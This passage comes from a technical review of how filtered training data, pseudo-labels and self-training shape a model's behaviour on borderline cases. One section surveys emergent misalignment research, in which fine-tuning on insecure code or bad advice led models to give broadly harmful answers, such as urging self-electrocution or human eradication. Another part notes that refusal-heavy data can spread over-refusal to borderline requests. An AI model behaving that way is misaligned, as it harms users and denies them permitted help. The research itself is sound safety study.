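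The effect on another prompt also depends on the probability $p$ that the model already gives its answer. A small change $\Delta z$ in the logit changes this probability by about $p(1-p)\,\Delta z$, so the same change in the logit has about 25 times as much effect at $p=0.5$ as at $p=0.99$. The model's behaviour on a case that is borderline for the filter is therefore unusually easy to change if $p$ is also near 0.5.

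### Three training sets from one pool

In the Gaussian example, positives centre on $x=1$ and negatives on $x=-1$, and a filter threshold of 0.95 corresponds to $x=1.47$. A developer could use that filter to build at least three different training sets, with different results for the borderline cases.

If the developer trains only on the clear positives, every example has the answer yes. A model that outputs yes for everything fits these data perfectly, and so does one that outputs yes above 1.47 and keeps its old answers below. The outcome therefore depends on the similarity function and the starting model. The table shows how strongly the first training step pushes the model toward yes at four points, relative to the push at $x=2$, if the model starts out undecided everywhere. The first two rows use the similarity $K(x,x')=e^{-(x-x')^2/2w^2}$, which falls off faster when the width $w$ is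 small. The last row is for logistic regression, which fits a straight line to the logit and has $K(x,x')=1+xx'$.

| Similarity | $x=2$ | $x=1$ | $x=0$ | $x=-1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow ($w=0.5$) | 100% | 28% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Wide ($w=2$) | 100% | 87% | 59% | 32% |
| Logistic regression | 100% | 60% | 19% | −21% |

With narrow similarity, borderline behaviour stays nearly unchanged at $x=0$, where the filter's score is 0.5, but not at $x=1$, where the score is 0.88. With wide similarity, it changes at both points. Logistic regression's prediction at $x=-1$ moves toward no, although it was trained on no negative examples, because tilting its line up on the right tilts it down on the left. In each case, predictions change more for excluded examples just below the threshold than for those further down, since they are closest to the training data. This may not hold in a real model, because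 two prompts with similar filter scores can have little in common.

Suppose the developer also keeps the clear negatives, those scoring 0.05 or less, and treats the filter's decisions as true labels. Labels assigned by a model and used this way are called pseudo-labels. The training set then has no examples between −1.47 and 1.47, a gap that contains about two thirds of the pool. A boundary anywhere in the gap fits the pseudo-labels perfectly. A boundary at −1.47 would reject 0.7% of the true positives and accept 68% of the negatives, and at 1.47 those percentages would be swapped. Many learners settle near the middle of a gap, which here is 0, the best possible boundary, because the two cutoffs are symmetric. If the developer instead labels everything that scores below 0.5 as negative and still requires 0.95 for a positive, the gap runs from 0 to 1.47. A boundary at its middle, 0.74, rejects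 40% of the true positives.

The worst case combines clear positives with unfiltered negatives. Between 0 and 1.47 most of the pool is positive, but the training set has only negatives there. A flexible learner, meaning one that can fit any boundary the data support, therefore learns to say no up to 1.47 and yes beyond it, which is the filter's own cut. It rejects 68% of the true positives. Trained on the whole pool, it would have put the boundary at 0 and rejected 16%. (Logistic regression would put its boundary somewhat below 1.47, because far more positives than negatives lie near the cut.)

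Training on this set changes the model's behaviour on borderline cases. A model that correctly output yes at $x=1$ before training learns to output no, because every nearby training example is labelled no. A refusal dataset has the same imbalance if it pairs only the most flagrant requests with refusals and pairs every sort of harmless request, including the suspicious-looking ones, with helpful answers.

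### When learning reaches the cases left out

Theorists who study self-training have a main condition for when a model can learn the right answers for unlabelled cases. This condition, called expansion, is that any sizeable group of unlabelled cases has many neighbours among the labelled ones.

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, apply the idea to a student model that trains on the pseudo-labels of a weaker teacher. The teacher labels some cases, which form the covered set $S$, and abstains on the rest, the uncovered set $T$. Each case $x$ has a neighbourhood $\mathcal{N}(x)$, which for a text might be its fluent paraphrases. Expansion from $T$ to $S$ holds with constants $c$ and $q$ if

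$$P\big(\mathcal{N}(U)\mid S\big) > c\,P(U\mid T)\quad\text{for every group } U\subset T \text{ with } P(U\mid T)>q$$

For example, if $c=0.5$, a group that makes up 40% of the uncovered cases must have neighbours that make up more than 20% of the covered ones. The theorem requires this only for the groups that the student's possible mistakes and correct answers can form. It treats the teacher's correct and incorrect labels separately and applies within one class of cases that share a true answer.

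The argument is by contradiction. Suppose the student gets many uncovered cases wrong. If it usually gives neighbours the same answer, it also gets their covered neighbours wrong. But most of those have correct labels, so the student would fit its training data badly. A student that fits the training data well can therefore make few such mistakes. In symbols,

$$\text{err}_T\;\le\;\Big(1+\frac{\alpha}{1-2\alpha}\Big)\rho\;+\;\max\Big(q,\;\frac{\varepsilon-c\,\alpha}{c\,(1-2\alpha)}\Big)$$

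where $\text{err}_T$ is the student's error rate on uncovered cases, $\varepsilon$ is how often it disagrees with the teacher on covered ones, and $\alpha$ is the teacher's error rate. The remaining term, $\rho$, is the share of uncovered cases for which the student answers some neighbour differently. In words, the student does well on cases it never saw if it is consistent between neighbours, fits the pseudo-labels, and has enough links from the uncovered cases to the covered ones. The bound applies only if $\varepsilon+\rho<c\,(1-q-\alpha)$.

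The limit on the student's error depends heavily on the number of links. If the teacher is wrong 2% of the time, the student disagrees with it on 3% of covered cases, $\rho=0.05$ and $q=0$, then the student's error on uncovered cases is at most 9% when $c=0.5$ and at most 34% when $c=0.1$. When $c=0.05$, the condition fails and the theorem gives no limit.

Expansion can fail even in the Gaussian example. If neighbours are points within 0.5 of each other, 72% of the positives below the cut have no neighbour above it. A model could get most of them wrong without affecting its training error.

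Lang and colleagues tested the condition on film reviews with a deliberately crude teacher. It labeled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appeared more often, and otherwise left the review unlabeled. The student was a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. On reviews the teacher left unlabeled, the student's worst error rates over five runs were 16% for negative reviews and 29% for positive ones, compared with 50% for random guessing. The theoretical limits were 37% and 33%, but these are rough estimates because the researchers could only estimate $c$ with a heuristic search.

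A different student could have learned only the rule. Lang and colleagues point out that a classifier that only counts words could put all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible". It would fit every pseudo-label but be useless on the other reviews. The flexible learner in the Gaussian example similarly reproduces the filter's cut. An earlier theorem on self-training, by Wei and colleagues, applies to this example only if the teacher covers at least two thirds of the cases. The new bound has no such minimum, but it requires a student whose representation connects the two sets. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) attributes that connection to overlap points, which are examples containing both an easy pattern the teacher can use and a harder one that only the student can learn.

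Models trained on the same data can differ in how well they apply what they learned to other cases. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small models on geometric facts about 5,175 cities, varying only the random starting weights and the order of the data. They then fine-tuned each model to compute the angle between two lines joining pairs of cities, using examples whose four cities were all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The median model reached 89% accuracy on new examples of these kinds. On examples that mixed the two regions, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, and 216 of the models scored no higher than a baseline range for failure. Pretraining loss poorly predicted which models would succeed.

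The researchers traced the difference to each model's internal map of the cities. In a separate version of the experiment, supplying the true coordinates raised accuracy on mixed examples from 17% to 90%, while supplying shuffled coordinates left it at 17%. The test used small models and an artificial task, but it shows that two models can fit the same fine-tuning data equally well and still perform differently on cases missing from that data.

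### A narrow dataset with broad effects

Expansion explains how learning can reach cases linked to the training data by a chain of resemblance. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour on cases much further from the training data. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) mentions answers that told users to electrocute themselves and advocated the eradication of humanity. Betley and colleagues named the effect emergent misalignment.

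*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) summarizes the original results for GPT-4o fine-tuned on vulnerable code. A judge model rated each answer for alignment and coherence, and an answer counted as misaligned if it was coherent but scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and in 6% on 48 preregistered questions. The broad misalignment largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course and trained on that instead. Training on secure code did not cause broad misalignment.

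Training on flawed code can change what a model says about dictators, a subject much further from the training data than an ambiguous request is from a flagrant one. Training on flagrant requests may therefore also change how a model responds to ambiguous ones.

### Competing explanations

The best-known explanation is that the model already represents different kinds of speaker, and that training on bad answers strengthens a bad one. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) showed that the effect also occurs outside code, by training GPT-4o on incorrect advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. Subtly wrong advice led to slightly more broad misalignment than blatantly wrong advice, which matters for filtering such data out. The difference may partly come from the scoring, because models trained on blatantly wrong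 advice gave more absurd answers, which the researchers counted as incoherent.

Wang and colleagues then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, to find features that became more active after fine-tuning. One represented a toxic persona. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made that model misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. Further training on 200 benign examples also fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. This result is easier to explain as a shift between existing personas than as a complete rebuilding of the model's values.

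Nadaf found a similar structure in one 14-billion-parameter model before any harmful fine-tuning. The model read identical answers, preceded by a description of the speaker as either reckless or cautious, and Nadaf recorded how its internal activity differed. The differences in four unrelated subject areas lay largely in the same few directions. Blocking those directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions had no effect. Adding them to the model that had not been fine-tuned produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. But blocking the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so the experiment does not show that the broad effect can be removed on its own.

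Nadaf also tested the first training step, in effect measuring the similarity-weighted sum from the start of this section. A step on insecure code pushed the model toward misaligned answers more than a step on the same code with an educational framing, but the difference was about 7% of the push the two steps shared. A step on ordinary chat pushed the model more than either. After 375 steps, models trained with the educational framing gave misaligned answers at least as often as models trained without it, so this smaller model's behaviour did not show the contrast that Betley and colleagues found in GPT-4o.

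Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the persona account and attribute emergent misalignment to ordinary generalization. They measured how far each of 822 user prompts was from the average fine-tuning prompt, using the model's internal activity before fine-tuning. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. The researchers calculated it from averages of up to 20 prompts, so individual prompts are less predictable. When they paraphrased a question or added random tokens to it, distance barely predicted how the harmfulness of the answer would change.

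Two of their other results are evidence against a single misaligned persona. First, models that learned from bad medical advice and from insecure code changed in almost unrelated directions. Removing the code-trained model's direction from the medical model raised the medical model's misalignment from 4.5% to 15.3%, while removing its own direction lowered it to 1.3%. Second, when the researchers instructed four models to be evil, the average correlation between distance and harmfulness was close to zero, although it was strongly positive in one model and strongly negative in another. The first result is hard to reconcile with Nadaf's finding that code shares the common directions, but the two studies used different models and extracted the directions in different ways.

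Fine-tuning may also weaken earlier safety training, as *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues. But Wang and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4o without safety training became about as misaligned as the standard one, which suggests that this isn't the full explanation. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), which summarizes earlier work, a model that behaves badly in general may be a more stable and lower-loss solution than one that behaves badly only on the narrow task, so training finds it more easily.

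Domingues and colleagues regard the question as open, since each explanation rests on its own mix of models, data and training methods. They also warn that measured rates of misalignment depend heavily on the questions asked, the judge and the cutoffs. Some of the explanations are compatible. If a model represents reckless speakers similarly in every subject, then examples of reckless speech are similar to one another in the sense of $K$, and a persona is one source of similarity between prompts on different subjects.

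### How long the training lasts

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the insecure-code experiment on 12 open models with two random seeds each. They counted a model as misaligned only if it did significantly worse than a copy trained on secure code. Two of the 12 models were misaligned with both seeds, and each had more than 200 billion parameters. GPT-4o also showed the effect.

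In the affected runs, broad misalignment appeared late in training. On average, the models had learned 93% of the insecure-coding task by the last checkpoint without significant misalignment. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping at that point avoided significant misalignment and kept at least 90% of the task performance. For GPT-4o, where outsiders cannot choose a checkpoint, a much lower learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance. Seven runs are a small sample, and the models may still have been misaligned at the earlier checkpoints by an amount too small to reach significance.

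Early stopping failed when the training data were more similar to the test questions. After training on reckless medical advice, all 12 models became misaligned on questions about harm and safety. The misalignment appeared after 38.6% of the training progress on average, and no stopping point avoided it while keeping 90% of the task performance. This result is more relevant to borderline cases because they are usually close to the training data.

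Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found a tighter link between learning the task and becoming misaligned. In most of their runs, misalignment grew steadily as the training loss fell. They trained one model on risky financial advice using several learning-rate schedules, and none meaningfully reduced broad harm while teaching the task equally well. They also found that prompts whose internal representations overlapped more with those of the training prompts shifted in more similar directions. In both studies, the amount of training mattered. The studies differ on whether a model can learn the task before it starts to overgeneralize, which seems to depend on how closely the task resembles the behaviour under test.

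### Which features spread

A change learned in training spreads to other cases most readily when it depends on a feature that all the training examples share and that the model already represents. Nadaf found that a fixed amount of bad data drawn from four subject areas caused more broad misalignment than the areas' separate effects could explain. A plausible reason is that examples from one area also share a topic, so the model can link what it learns to that topic, while examples from four areas have little in common except that they are bad.

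The format of training examples can limit how broadly a model generalizes from them. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as functions in a program, and insecure code as answers to requests for advice. On test questions in ordinary conversational form, the code versions caused about half as much broad misalignment on average as advice versions with the same content.

A filter that keeps only the examples a classifier selects tends to leave examples that are similar to each other. If they all show refusals, a model trained on them can start refusing borderline requests too. Its responses to those requests can also pick up incidental features that the filter favours, such as short answers or an encyclopaedic style. How far these tendencies spread depends on which similarities between examples the starting model represents and on how long it is trained.

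Training on clear cases does not teach the model exactly where the boundary is. Clear cases show how to behave on either side of a gap, but not where in the gap the behaviour should change. A few labelled examples from inside the gap would narrow the possibilities, but a single example might not. At $x=0.5$ in the Gaussian example, 27% of the pool is negative, so a single label there would mislead the model about the boundary more than a quarter of the time.

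## When keeping clear cases is the better choice in theory

Borderline examples would fill the gap in training data that contains only clear cases, but they are mislabeled more often. Theorists who study data pruning (deliberately discarding training examples) have calculated which effect is larger in a model simple enough to solve exactly. The answer depends on how much data there is and whether the labels are more accurate than the filter.

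### A flat boundary and three directions

Each input $x$ is a list of $N$ independent numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Any direction $w$ in this space defines a classifier, $\text{sign}(x\cdot w)$, which answers yes on one side of a flat boundary through the origin and no on the other. Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, work with three such directions:

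- The truth, $w_*$, gives every test case its correct label.
- The labeller, $w_g$, which they call the generator, gives the training examples their labels.
- The filter, $w_o$, scores the training examples and decides which to keep.

Two classifiers whose directions are $\theta$ degrees apart label a fraction $\theta/180$ of inputs differently, so a labeller whose direction is 18° from the true one mislabels 10% of the examples.

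An example's margin is its distance from the filter's boundary, $|x\cdot w_o|$. The literature compares two rules:

$$\text{keep easy: } |x\cdot w_o|\ge\alpha, \qquad \text{keep hard: } |x\cdot w_o|\le\alpha$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the share of examples that pass the filter. An "easy" example is a clear case, positive or negative, and a "hard" one has a filter score near 0.5. These names refer only to the filter's score. The student is the model in training, a fourth linear classifier that learns from the kept examples with the labeller's labels.

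### Scarce and abundant data

In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) introduced the idea that the better rule depends on the size of the dataset. They assumed perfect labels and varied $P/N$, the number of examples per input dimension. When $P/N$ was small, a student trained on the hardest examples did worse than one trained on a random selection of the same size, and keeping the easiest examples worked better. When $P/N$ was large, the hardest examples beat a random selection by a wide margin. The researchers saw the same switch when they trained an image-recognition network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. They explain that easy examples show roughly where the boundary lies, while hard ones add fine detail that is of little use until the student has learned the boundary's rough position.

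*Hard Way, The Only Way* (Dohmatob, 2026) derives both parts of the pattern for a student trained with least squares, which minimizes the squared difference between the student's output and a label of +1 or −1.

Take scarce data first. With far fewer examples than dimensions, the student's direction is roughly the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. Every example adds its margin to the component along the truth and adds random noise in all the other directions. The amount of noise is about the same for each example, so one with a tiny margin contributes noise and almost no signal. An example is worth keeping only if its margin is at least half the average margin of the examples kept. With perfect labels and a perfect filter, this means keeping the easiest 54% of the pool, for an error of about

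$$\frac{1}{2}-0.286\sqrt{\frac{P}{N}}$$

Without a filter, the same calculation gives 0.254 instead of 0.286. Discarding nearly half the data therefore helps about as much as collecting 27% more of it. This benefit depends on a good filter. If the filter's direction carries little information about the labels, using all the data is best.

With abundant data, the random noise averages out and another source of error takes over. Least squares penalizes any output other than exactly +1 or −1, but a linear function gives larger outputs further from its boundary. The student cannot fit examples at many different distances all at once, and the misfit disturbs its direction. If all the examples lie at the same distance, there is no misfit. With perfect labels and a perfect filter, the error is

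$$E=\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\sqrt{\frac{N}{pP-N}\cdot\frac{\text{Var}(T)\;\mathbb{E}[T^2]}{\mathbb{E}[T]^2}}$$

where $T$ is the margin of a kept example and $pP$ is the number of examples kept. Keeping only a narrow band of margins makes the variance small, but the first factor grows if the number of examples falls too close to $N$. The best compromise is to keep just $2N$ examples, in a thin band near the boundary. The error is then about $0.230\,N/P$, whereas without a filter it shrinks only as the square root of $N/P$.

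For example, with 40 dimensions and 40,000 examples, the formula gives an error of 0.76% for a student that trains on everything. Training on the best 80 examples lowers the error to 0.023%. The band has to start slightly away from the boundary because the margins of the examples closest to it differ by large factors. The plain keep-hard rule includes those examples, and its error is slightly higher, at $0.266\,N/P$.

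Part of this gain comes from correcting the slow rate at which error falls under squared loss on unfiltered data. The linear classifier that Sorscher and colleagues studied already reaches an error proportional to $N/P$ without filtering. Dohmatob associates the slow rate with loss functions that lack an exponential tail, such as squared loss. The logarithmic loss used in fine-tuning has such a tail, so the same improvement may not appear there.

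The filter must also be very accurate. If its boundary is at an angle to the true boundary, examples near the filter's boundary can be far from the true one and carry little information about it. Sorscher and colleagues calculated that, for a very large dataset, keeping less than 24% of the data brings no further improvement when the filter's boundary is 10° from the true one. At 20°, the limit is 46%.

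### Trusting the filter or trusting the labels

When a model or a hurried annotator writes the labels, some will be wrong. Dohmatob and colleagues prove a theorem about this situation for unlimited data. It compares all symmetric rules that keep the same share of the examples. A symmetric rule depends only on the margin, so it treats both classes alike.

1. If the labeller and the filter are both excellent, keep-hard gives the lowest error.
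2. If the labeller is poor and the filter is excellent, keep-easy gives the lowest error.

The reason lies in which direction the student learns. Let $t=x\cdot w_o$ be the filter's signed score. Let $z$ be the input's component at right angles to the filter, in the plane that contains both the filter and the labeller. When the truth also lies in that plane, the student's direction makes an angle $\psi$ with the filter's, where

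$$\tan\psi=\frac{\mathbb{E}[yz\mid\text{kept}]\;\mathbb{E}[t^2\mid\text{kept}]}{\mathbb{E}[yt\mid\text{kept}]}$$

Among clear cases, $t$ almost determines the label $y$. Since $y$ then depends little on $z$, the angle is close to zero and the student learns a direction close to the filter's. Near the filter's boundary, $t$ is small, so $z$ largely determines the label and the student learns a direction close to the labeller's.

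The table shows the student's error on all test cases, calculated with this formula. The filter and the labeller are 18° apart, and the rule keeps half of the examples.

| Training data | Perfect filter, labeller wrong on 10% | Perfect labeller, filter wrong on 10% |
|---|---|---|
| All examples | 10% | 0% |
| Hardest half | 8.5% | 1.5% |
| Easiest half | 0.7% | 9.3% |

In both columns, the keep-easy student is 1.2° from the filter and the keep-hard student is 2.8° from the labeller. Keeping only clear cases amounts to trusting the filter more than the labels. This removes nearly all the damage from a poor labeller, but if the filter is poor, the student copies its mistakes.

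With a perfect filter, leaving out the borderline cases improves the student's behaviour on those cases. The labeller is wrong on about 20% of the hardest half and 0.3% of the easiest half. A student trained on everything reproduces these mistakes, while one trained only on the easiest half gets about 1.3% of the hardest half wrong. A keep filter can therefore change a model's behaviour on the cases it excludes, contrary to the expectation that it would stay the same.

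In the second column, no filter beats using all the data. The theorem only ranks filters that keep equal shares of the data, so it does not show that filtering is worthwhile. To test this, Dohmatob and colleagues simulated datasets of 100 or 5,000 examples, with a perfect or an imperfect labeller. In each of the four settings, they compared keep-hard with random selection for a range of shares. The student did best with all the data in three of the settings. Discarding most of the examples helped only with 5,000 examples and a perfect labeller. The comparison did not include keep-easy, so it is consistent with the table's first column, where keep-easy makes up for a poor labeller.

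Dohmatob and colleagues also looked for the switch between rules in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. One pretrained model supplied both the pseudo-labels and the filter scores. Keep-easy gave the lower error when that model had been trained on 160,000 images, and keep-hard did when it had been trained on 1.2 million. They attribute the change to the labeller's quality, but the amount of data and the quality of the filter changed too, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The experiment also doesn't match the theorem's second case, which needs a filter much better than the labeller. If one linear model both labels and filters the data, and data are unlimited, the student copies that model whatever share the rule keeps. The difference between scarce and abundant data would explain the ImageNet result at least as well as the labeller's quality does.

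### A thousand examples for competition mathematics

Dohmatob and colleagues use their theory to explain two seemingly conflicting findings about reasoning models, which are language models that write out long solutions before answering. In 2025, the methods LIMO and s1 achieved strong results by fine-tuning on small sets of difficult mathematics problems. Other work found that more data kept helping. The table combines the scores Dohmatob and colleagues collected for the AIME, an American mathematics competition. All the models started from Qwen2.5-32B.

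| Fine-tuning examples | AIME 2024, all questions | AIME, hardest questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000, curated by s1 | 56.7% | |
| 59,000, the pool s1 chose from | 53.3% | |
| 1,000, from OpenR1-Math | | 28.4% |
| 2,000 | | 35.4% |
| 10,000 | | 52.1% |
| 114,000, OpenThinker | 50.2% | 47.9% |
| 1 million, OpenThinker2 | | 64.9% |

In their interpretation, the base model acts as the labeller. It is already good at most of the questions, which puts it in the only setting where a small set of hard examples works best. It is weak on the hardest questions, and a weak labeller needs more data.

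The evidence for this is thin. AIME 2024 had 30 questions, so the gap between 56.7% and 53.3% is a single question. OpenThinker is the only fine-tuned model with a score in both columns, and the model trained on s1's curated examples has no score on the hardest questions. More data did not always help on those questions, since a model trained on 10,000 examples scored higher than OpenThinker, which was trained on 114,000.

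The comparison with the theory is also loose. In the theory, the student learns from the labeller's answers. For LIMO and s1, the solutions came from a larger model such as DeepSeek's R1, rather than the base model, as Dohmatob and colleagues mention elsewhere in the paper. With R1 as the labeller, the base model's weakness on hard questions does not indicate how good the labels are. The curation may also have favoured varied problems, not just difficult ones, and the theory does not account for variety because it ranks problems only by difficulty.

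### How far the theory carries over to fine-tuning

Dohmatob and colleagues list several limits of the theory in the 2026 conference version of their paper. The theory assumes normally distributed inputs and two classes, and it does not cover non-linear models or repeated passes over the data. Fine-tuning a language model violates all of these assumptions, but some of the conclusions hold up better than others.

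The effect of dataset size has the most support. In *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) sorted mathematics problems into seven bands by the length of their worked solutions, then fine-tuned two Qwen models on between 1,000 and 128,000 problems from each band. For a given number of problems, a middle level of difficulty worked best, and the best level rose as the number grew. In a test on another dataset, removing the longest 10% of solutions helped when the training set was small and hurt when it was large. Removing the shortest 10% began to help only with large sets. These results agree with the direction of the switch that Sorscher and colleagues predicted. However, solution length measures how difficult a problem is for a model, and a filter might score a long, correct solution with complete confidence.

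It is harder to say what counts as scarce. The relevant $N$ seems closer to the number of things the model still has to learn, which nobody can know in advance, than to its number of weights. A language model has far more weights than a typical fine-tuning set has examples, so if $N$ were the number of weights, data would always be scarce and keep-easy would always be the better rule. But when Sorscher and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained image model on 10% of CIFAR-10, chosen for difficulty, it matched or exceeded the same model fine-tuned on the whole collection, presumably because pretraining had already taught it the basics. Liu and colleagues' results fit this view, since the stronger of their two models benefited from a wider range of difficulty.

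The assumption that difficulty lies along a single direction is less realistic. In the theory, selecting examples by $x\cdot w_o$ doesn't change how much the data varies in directions perpendicular to $w_o$. Real scores correlate with topic and style, as with the classifiers that favoured science pages and encyclopaedic prose, so a strict cut also makes the data less varied in other ways. On ImageNet, every difficulty score that Sorscher and colleagues tested worsened the imbalance between classes, and they had to rebalance the selections to maintain performance.

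Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, found a similar problem in language models. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on three sets of multiple-choice questions, using five difficulty scores to pick the hardest 1% to 75% of the examples. Random selection often did at least as well as the best score. To find out why, they clustered the examples by the model's internal representations and measured how far each selection departed from the full dataset's mix of clusters. Larger departures were associated with lower accuracy (correlations between −0.71 and −0.90). Picking one example from each cluster, regardless of difficulty, did about as well as random selection on these tasks. On a much more diverse mixture of instructions, this method beat all the others when the selection was small. The study did not test keeping the easiest examples, but a keep-easy rule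 based on a similar score could narrow the data in the same way.

Keep-easy's success on borderline cases depends on the student being linear. The clear cases on either side of the gap fix the direction of a flat boundary through the origin, which leaves it almost no room to move within the gap, whereas a flexible model's boundary could fall anywhere in it. The drop in borderline errors from 20% to 1.3% therefore shows what clear cases can achieve when the model is limited to boundaries of the right shape. A language model might come close if its pretrained representation already separates the two classes along a simple direction, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

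The theory also assumes that the filter keeps clear cases of both classes, but a keep filter for a wanted behaviour often keeps only clear positives. This makes no difference in the linear model, because the boundary passes through the origin and a positive example at $x$ constrains the student exactly as a negative one at $-x$ does. A language model has no such symmetry, and it can fit a set of refusals by refusing everything. The argument for keep-easy better fits a dataset that pairs clearly harmful requests with refusals and clearly harmless ones with helpful answers. It does not cover clear positives combined with unfiltered negatives.

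Finally, the theorems rank rules by average error. A linear student makes nearly all of its mistakes close to the true boundary, so its average error is a reasonable guide to how it handles borderline cases. But in a language model, performance on clear and borderline cases can move in opposite directions. If 90% of the test cases are clear, and accuracy rises by 2 points on those and falls by 10 points on the rest, average accuracy still rises by 0.8 points.

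Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on artificial arithmetic problems, whose difficulty they controlled through the number of operations. Fine-tuning on relatively easy problems raised accuracy on easy test problems but left it lower on harder ones than before fine-tuning. When they trained on very hard problems with too few examples, accuracy fell at every level of difficulty.

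## Experiments with confident and uncertain training examples

Self-training applies a keep filter to a model's own answers. The developer has a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Training*, describe a loop of four steps:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled examples.
2. Use it to predict labels for the unlabelled ones.
3. Add the most confident of these pseudo-labels, usually those above a threshold, to the training set.
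4. Train a new classifier on the larger set, and repeat until no more examples pass.

FixMatch, an image-classification method from 2020, applies a confidence threshold of 0.95 at every training step. The model labels a lightly altered copy of an image, such as a cropped one. If its confidence reaches 0.95, it trains to give a heavily altered copy the same label. The second copy is heavily altered because a model has little to learn from an image it already classifies with 95% confidence. An image that fails the threshold early in training can pass later, whereas a pipeline that filters its data once, like *ThinkSafe*, excludes a rejected example permanently.

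### Confirmation bias and the cost of a threshold

Suppose a model gives a photograph of a wolf a 60% probability of being a dog. Training the model on the photograph with the label "dog" raises that probability, and raises it for similar photographs of wolves too. In the next round the model may give "dog" a 97% probability, which is enough for the wrong label to pass even a strict threshold. Wrong pseudo-labels thus reinforce the errors that produced them, which researchers call confirmation bias.

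A confidence threshold reduces the harm from wrong pseudo-labels if, as is usually assumed, the model makes most of its mistakes near its decision boundary. In the Gaussian example, the best possible classifier gives wrong pseudo-labels to 2% of the examples that score above 0.95 and to 23% of those between 0.5 and 0.95. Amini and colleagues point out that accepting every pseudo-label at once would gain nothing, because the second classifier would perform just like the first. They also warn against very high thresholds, because confidence scores can be biased when there are few labels.

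The threshold also distorts the sample. Jin, Che and Chen (2024), in *Rethinking Self-training for Semi-supervised Landmark Detection*, measured this for a model that marks fixed points on photographs of faces. They trained it on the 1.6% of a collection that had labels and used it to label the rest. They then compared the positions of these pseudo-labels with the true positions using the KL divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they match. The divergence was 0.45 for all the pseudo-labels and 1.69 for the confident ones alone, so the confident labels were less representative of the whole collection even though they were more accurate.

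When Jin and colleagues dropped the threshold and trained on all the pseudo-labels in every round, the model's accuracy soon plateaued at a poor level, and its pseudo-labels began to get worse after two rounds. The model kept improving when they used the confident pseudo-labels first and added the others gradually.

### Returning discarded images to training

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning*, examined which images a threshold discards. They took a FixMatch model halfway through its training on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, of which only 200 had labels. For each image they calculated

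$$R=\frac{\text{distance to the centre of its own category}}{\text{distance to the nearest centre of another category}}$$

with distances in the model's internal representation and centres based on the true labels. An image with $R$ close to 1 lies roughly on the boundary between two categories. The accepted images had an average $R$ of 0.57 and the rejected ones 1.01. Just under half of the rejected images were closer to the centre of a wrong category than to their own. In this experiment, then, images with low filter scores also tended to lie near the boundary between categories, although the two properties need not go together.

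The researchers then returned some of these rejected images to training. They added a small second network that gives each rejected image a corrected label, which spreads probability over the categories, and a score for how useful the image would be with that label. To train this network, the program gives the main model a trial update on the corrected labels and measures its loss on the labelled and high-confidence images. It adjusts the second network to reduce that loss, then undoes the trial update. The main model continues to train on everything that passed the threshold, along with the highest-scoring 20% to 50% of the rejected images, using their corrected labels.

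Jiang and colleagues added this procedure to five self-training methods and tested each on three image collections with two numbers of labels, for 30 settings. The average error over three runs fell in every setting, by 0.02 to 4.97 percentage points, with a mean of 1.49. However, error rose in 17 of the 90 pairs of individual runs. The benefit was larger with fewer labels, averaging 2.14 points in the three settings where labels were scarcest.

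They tested accuracy near the boundary using FlexMatch, a variant of FixMatch that adapts the threshold to each category. Also training on rescued images raised the FlexMatch model's accuracy on a fixed set of images near the boundary from 33.3% to 46.1%. Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.90 also let more uncertain images into training, but it raised accuracy near the boundary only to 34.2% and slightly reduced overall accuracy.

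The gain of 12.8 points comes from a single run and compares each model at its best stage of training. When the two models were compared at 20 matching stages, the model with rescued images was ahead at 18 of them, by at most 9 points. The researchers also used the ordinary model to pick the boundary images, which could favour any other model. This effect was probably small, because the lower-threshold model had the same advantage and gained less than one point.

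The most informative test varied the labels of the returned images. The table gives the error on CIFAR-100 with 100 labels, averaged over three runs.

| Treatment of rejected images | FlexMatch | FreeMatch | RegMixMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| All left out | 42.68% | 38.08% | 39.55% |
| Useful ones returned with original labels | 45.21% | 38.27% | 44.51% |
| Random ones returned with corrected labels | 42.91% | 36.59% | 40.25% |
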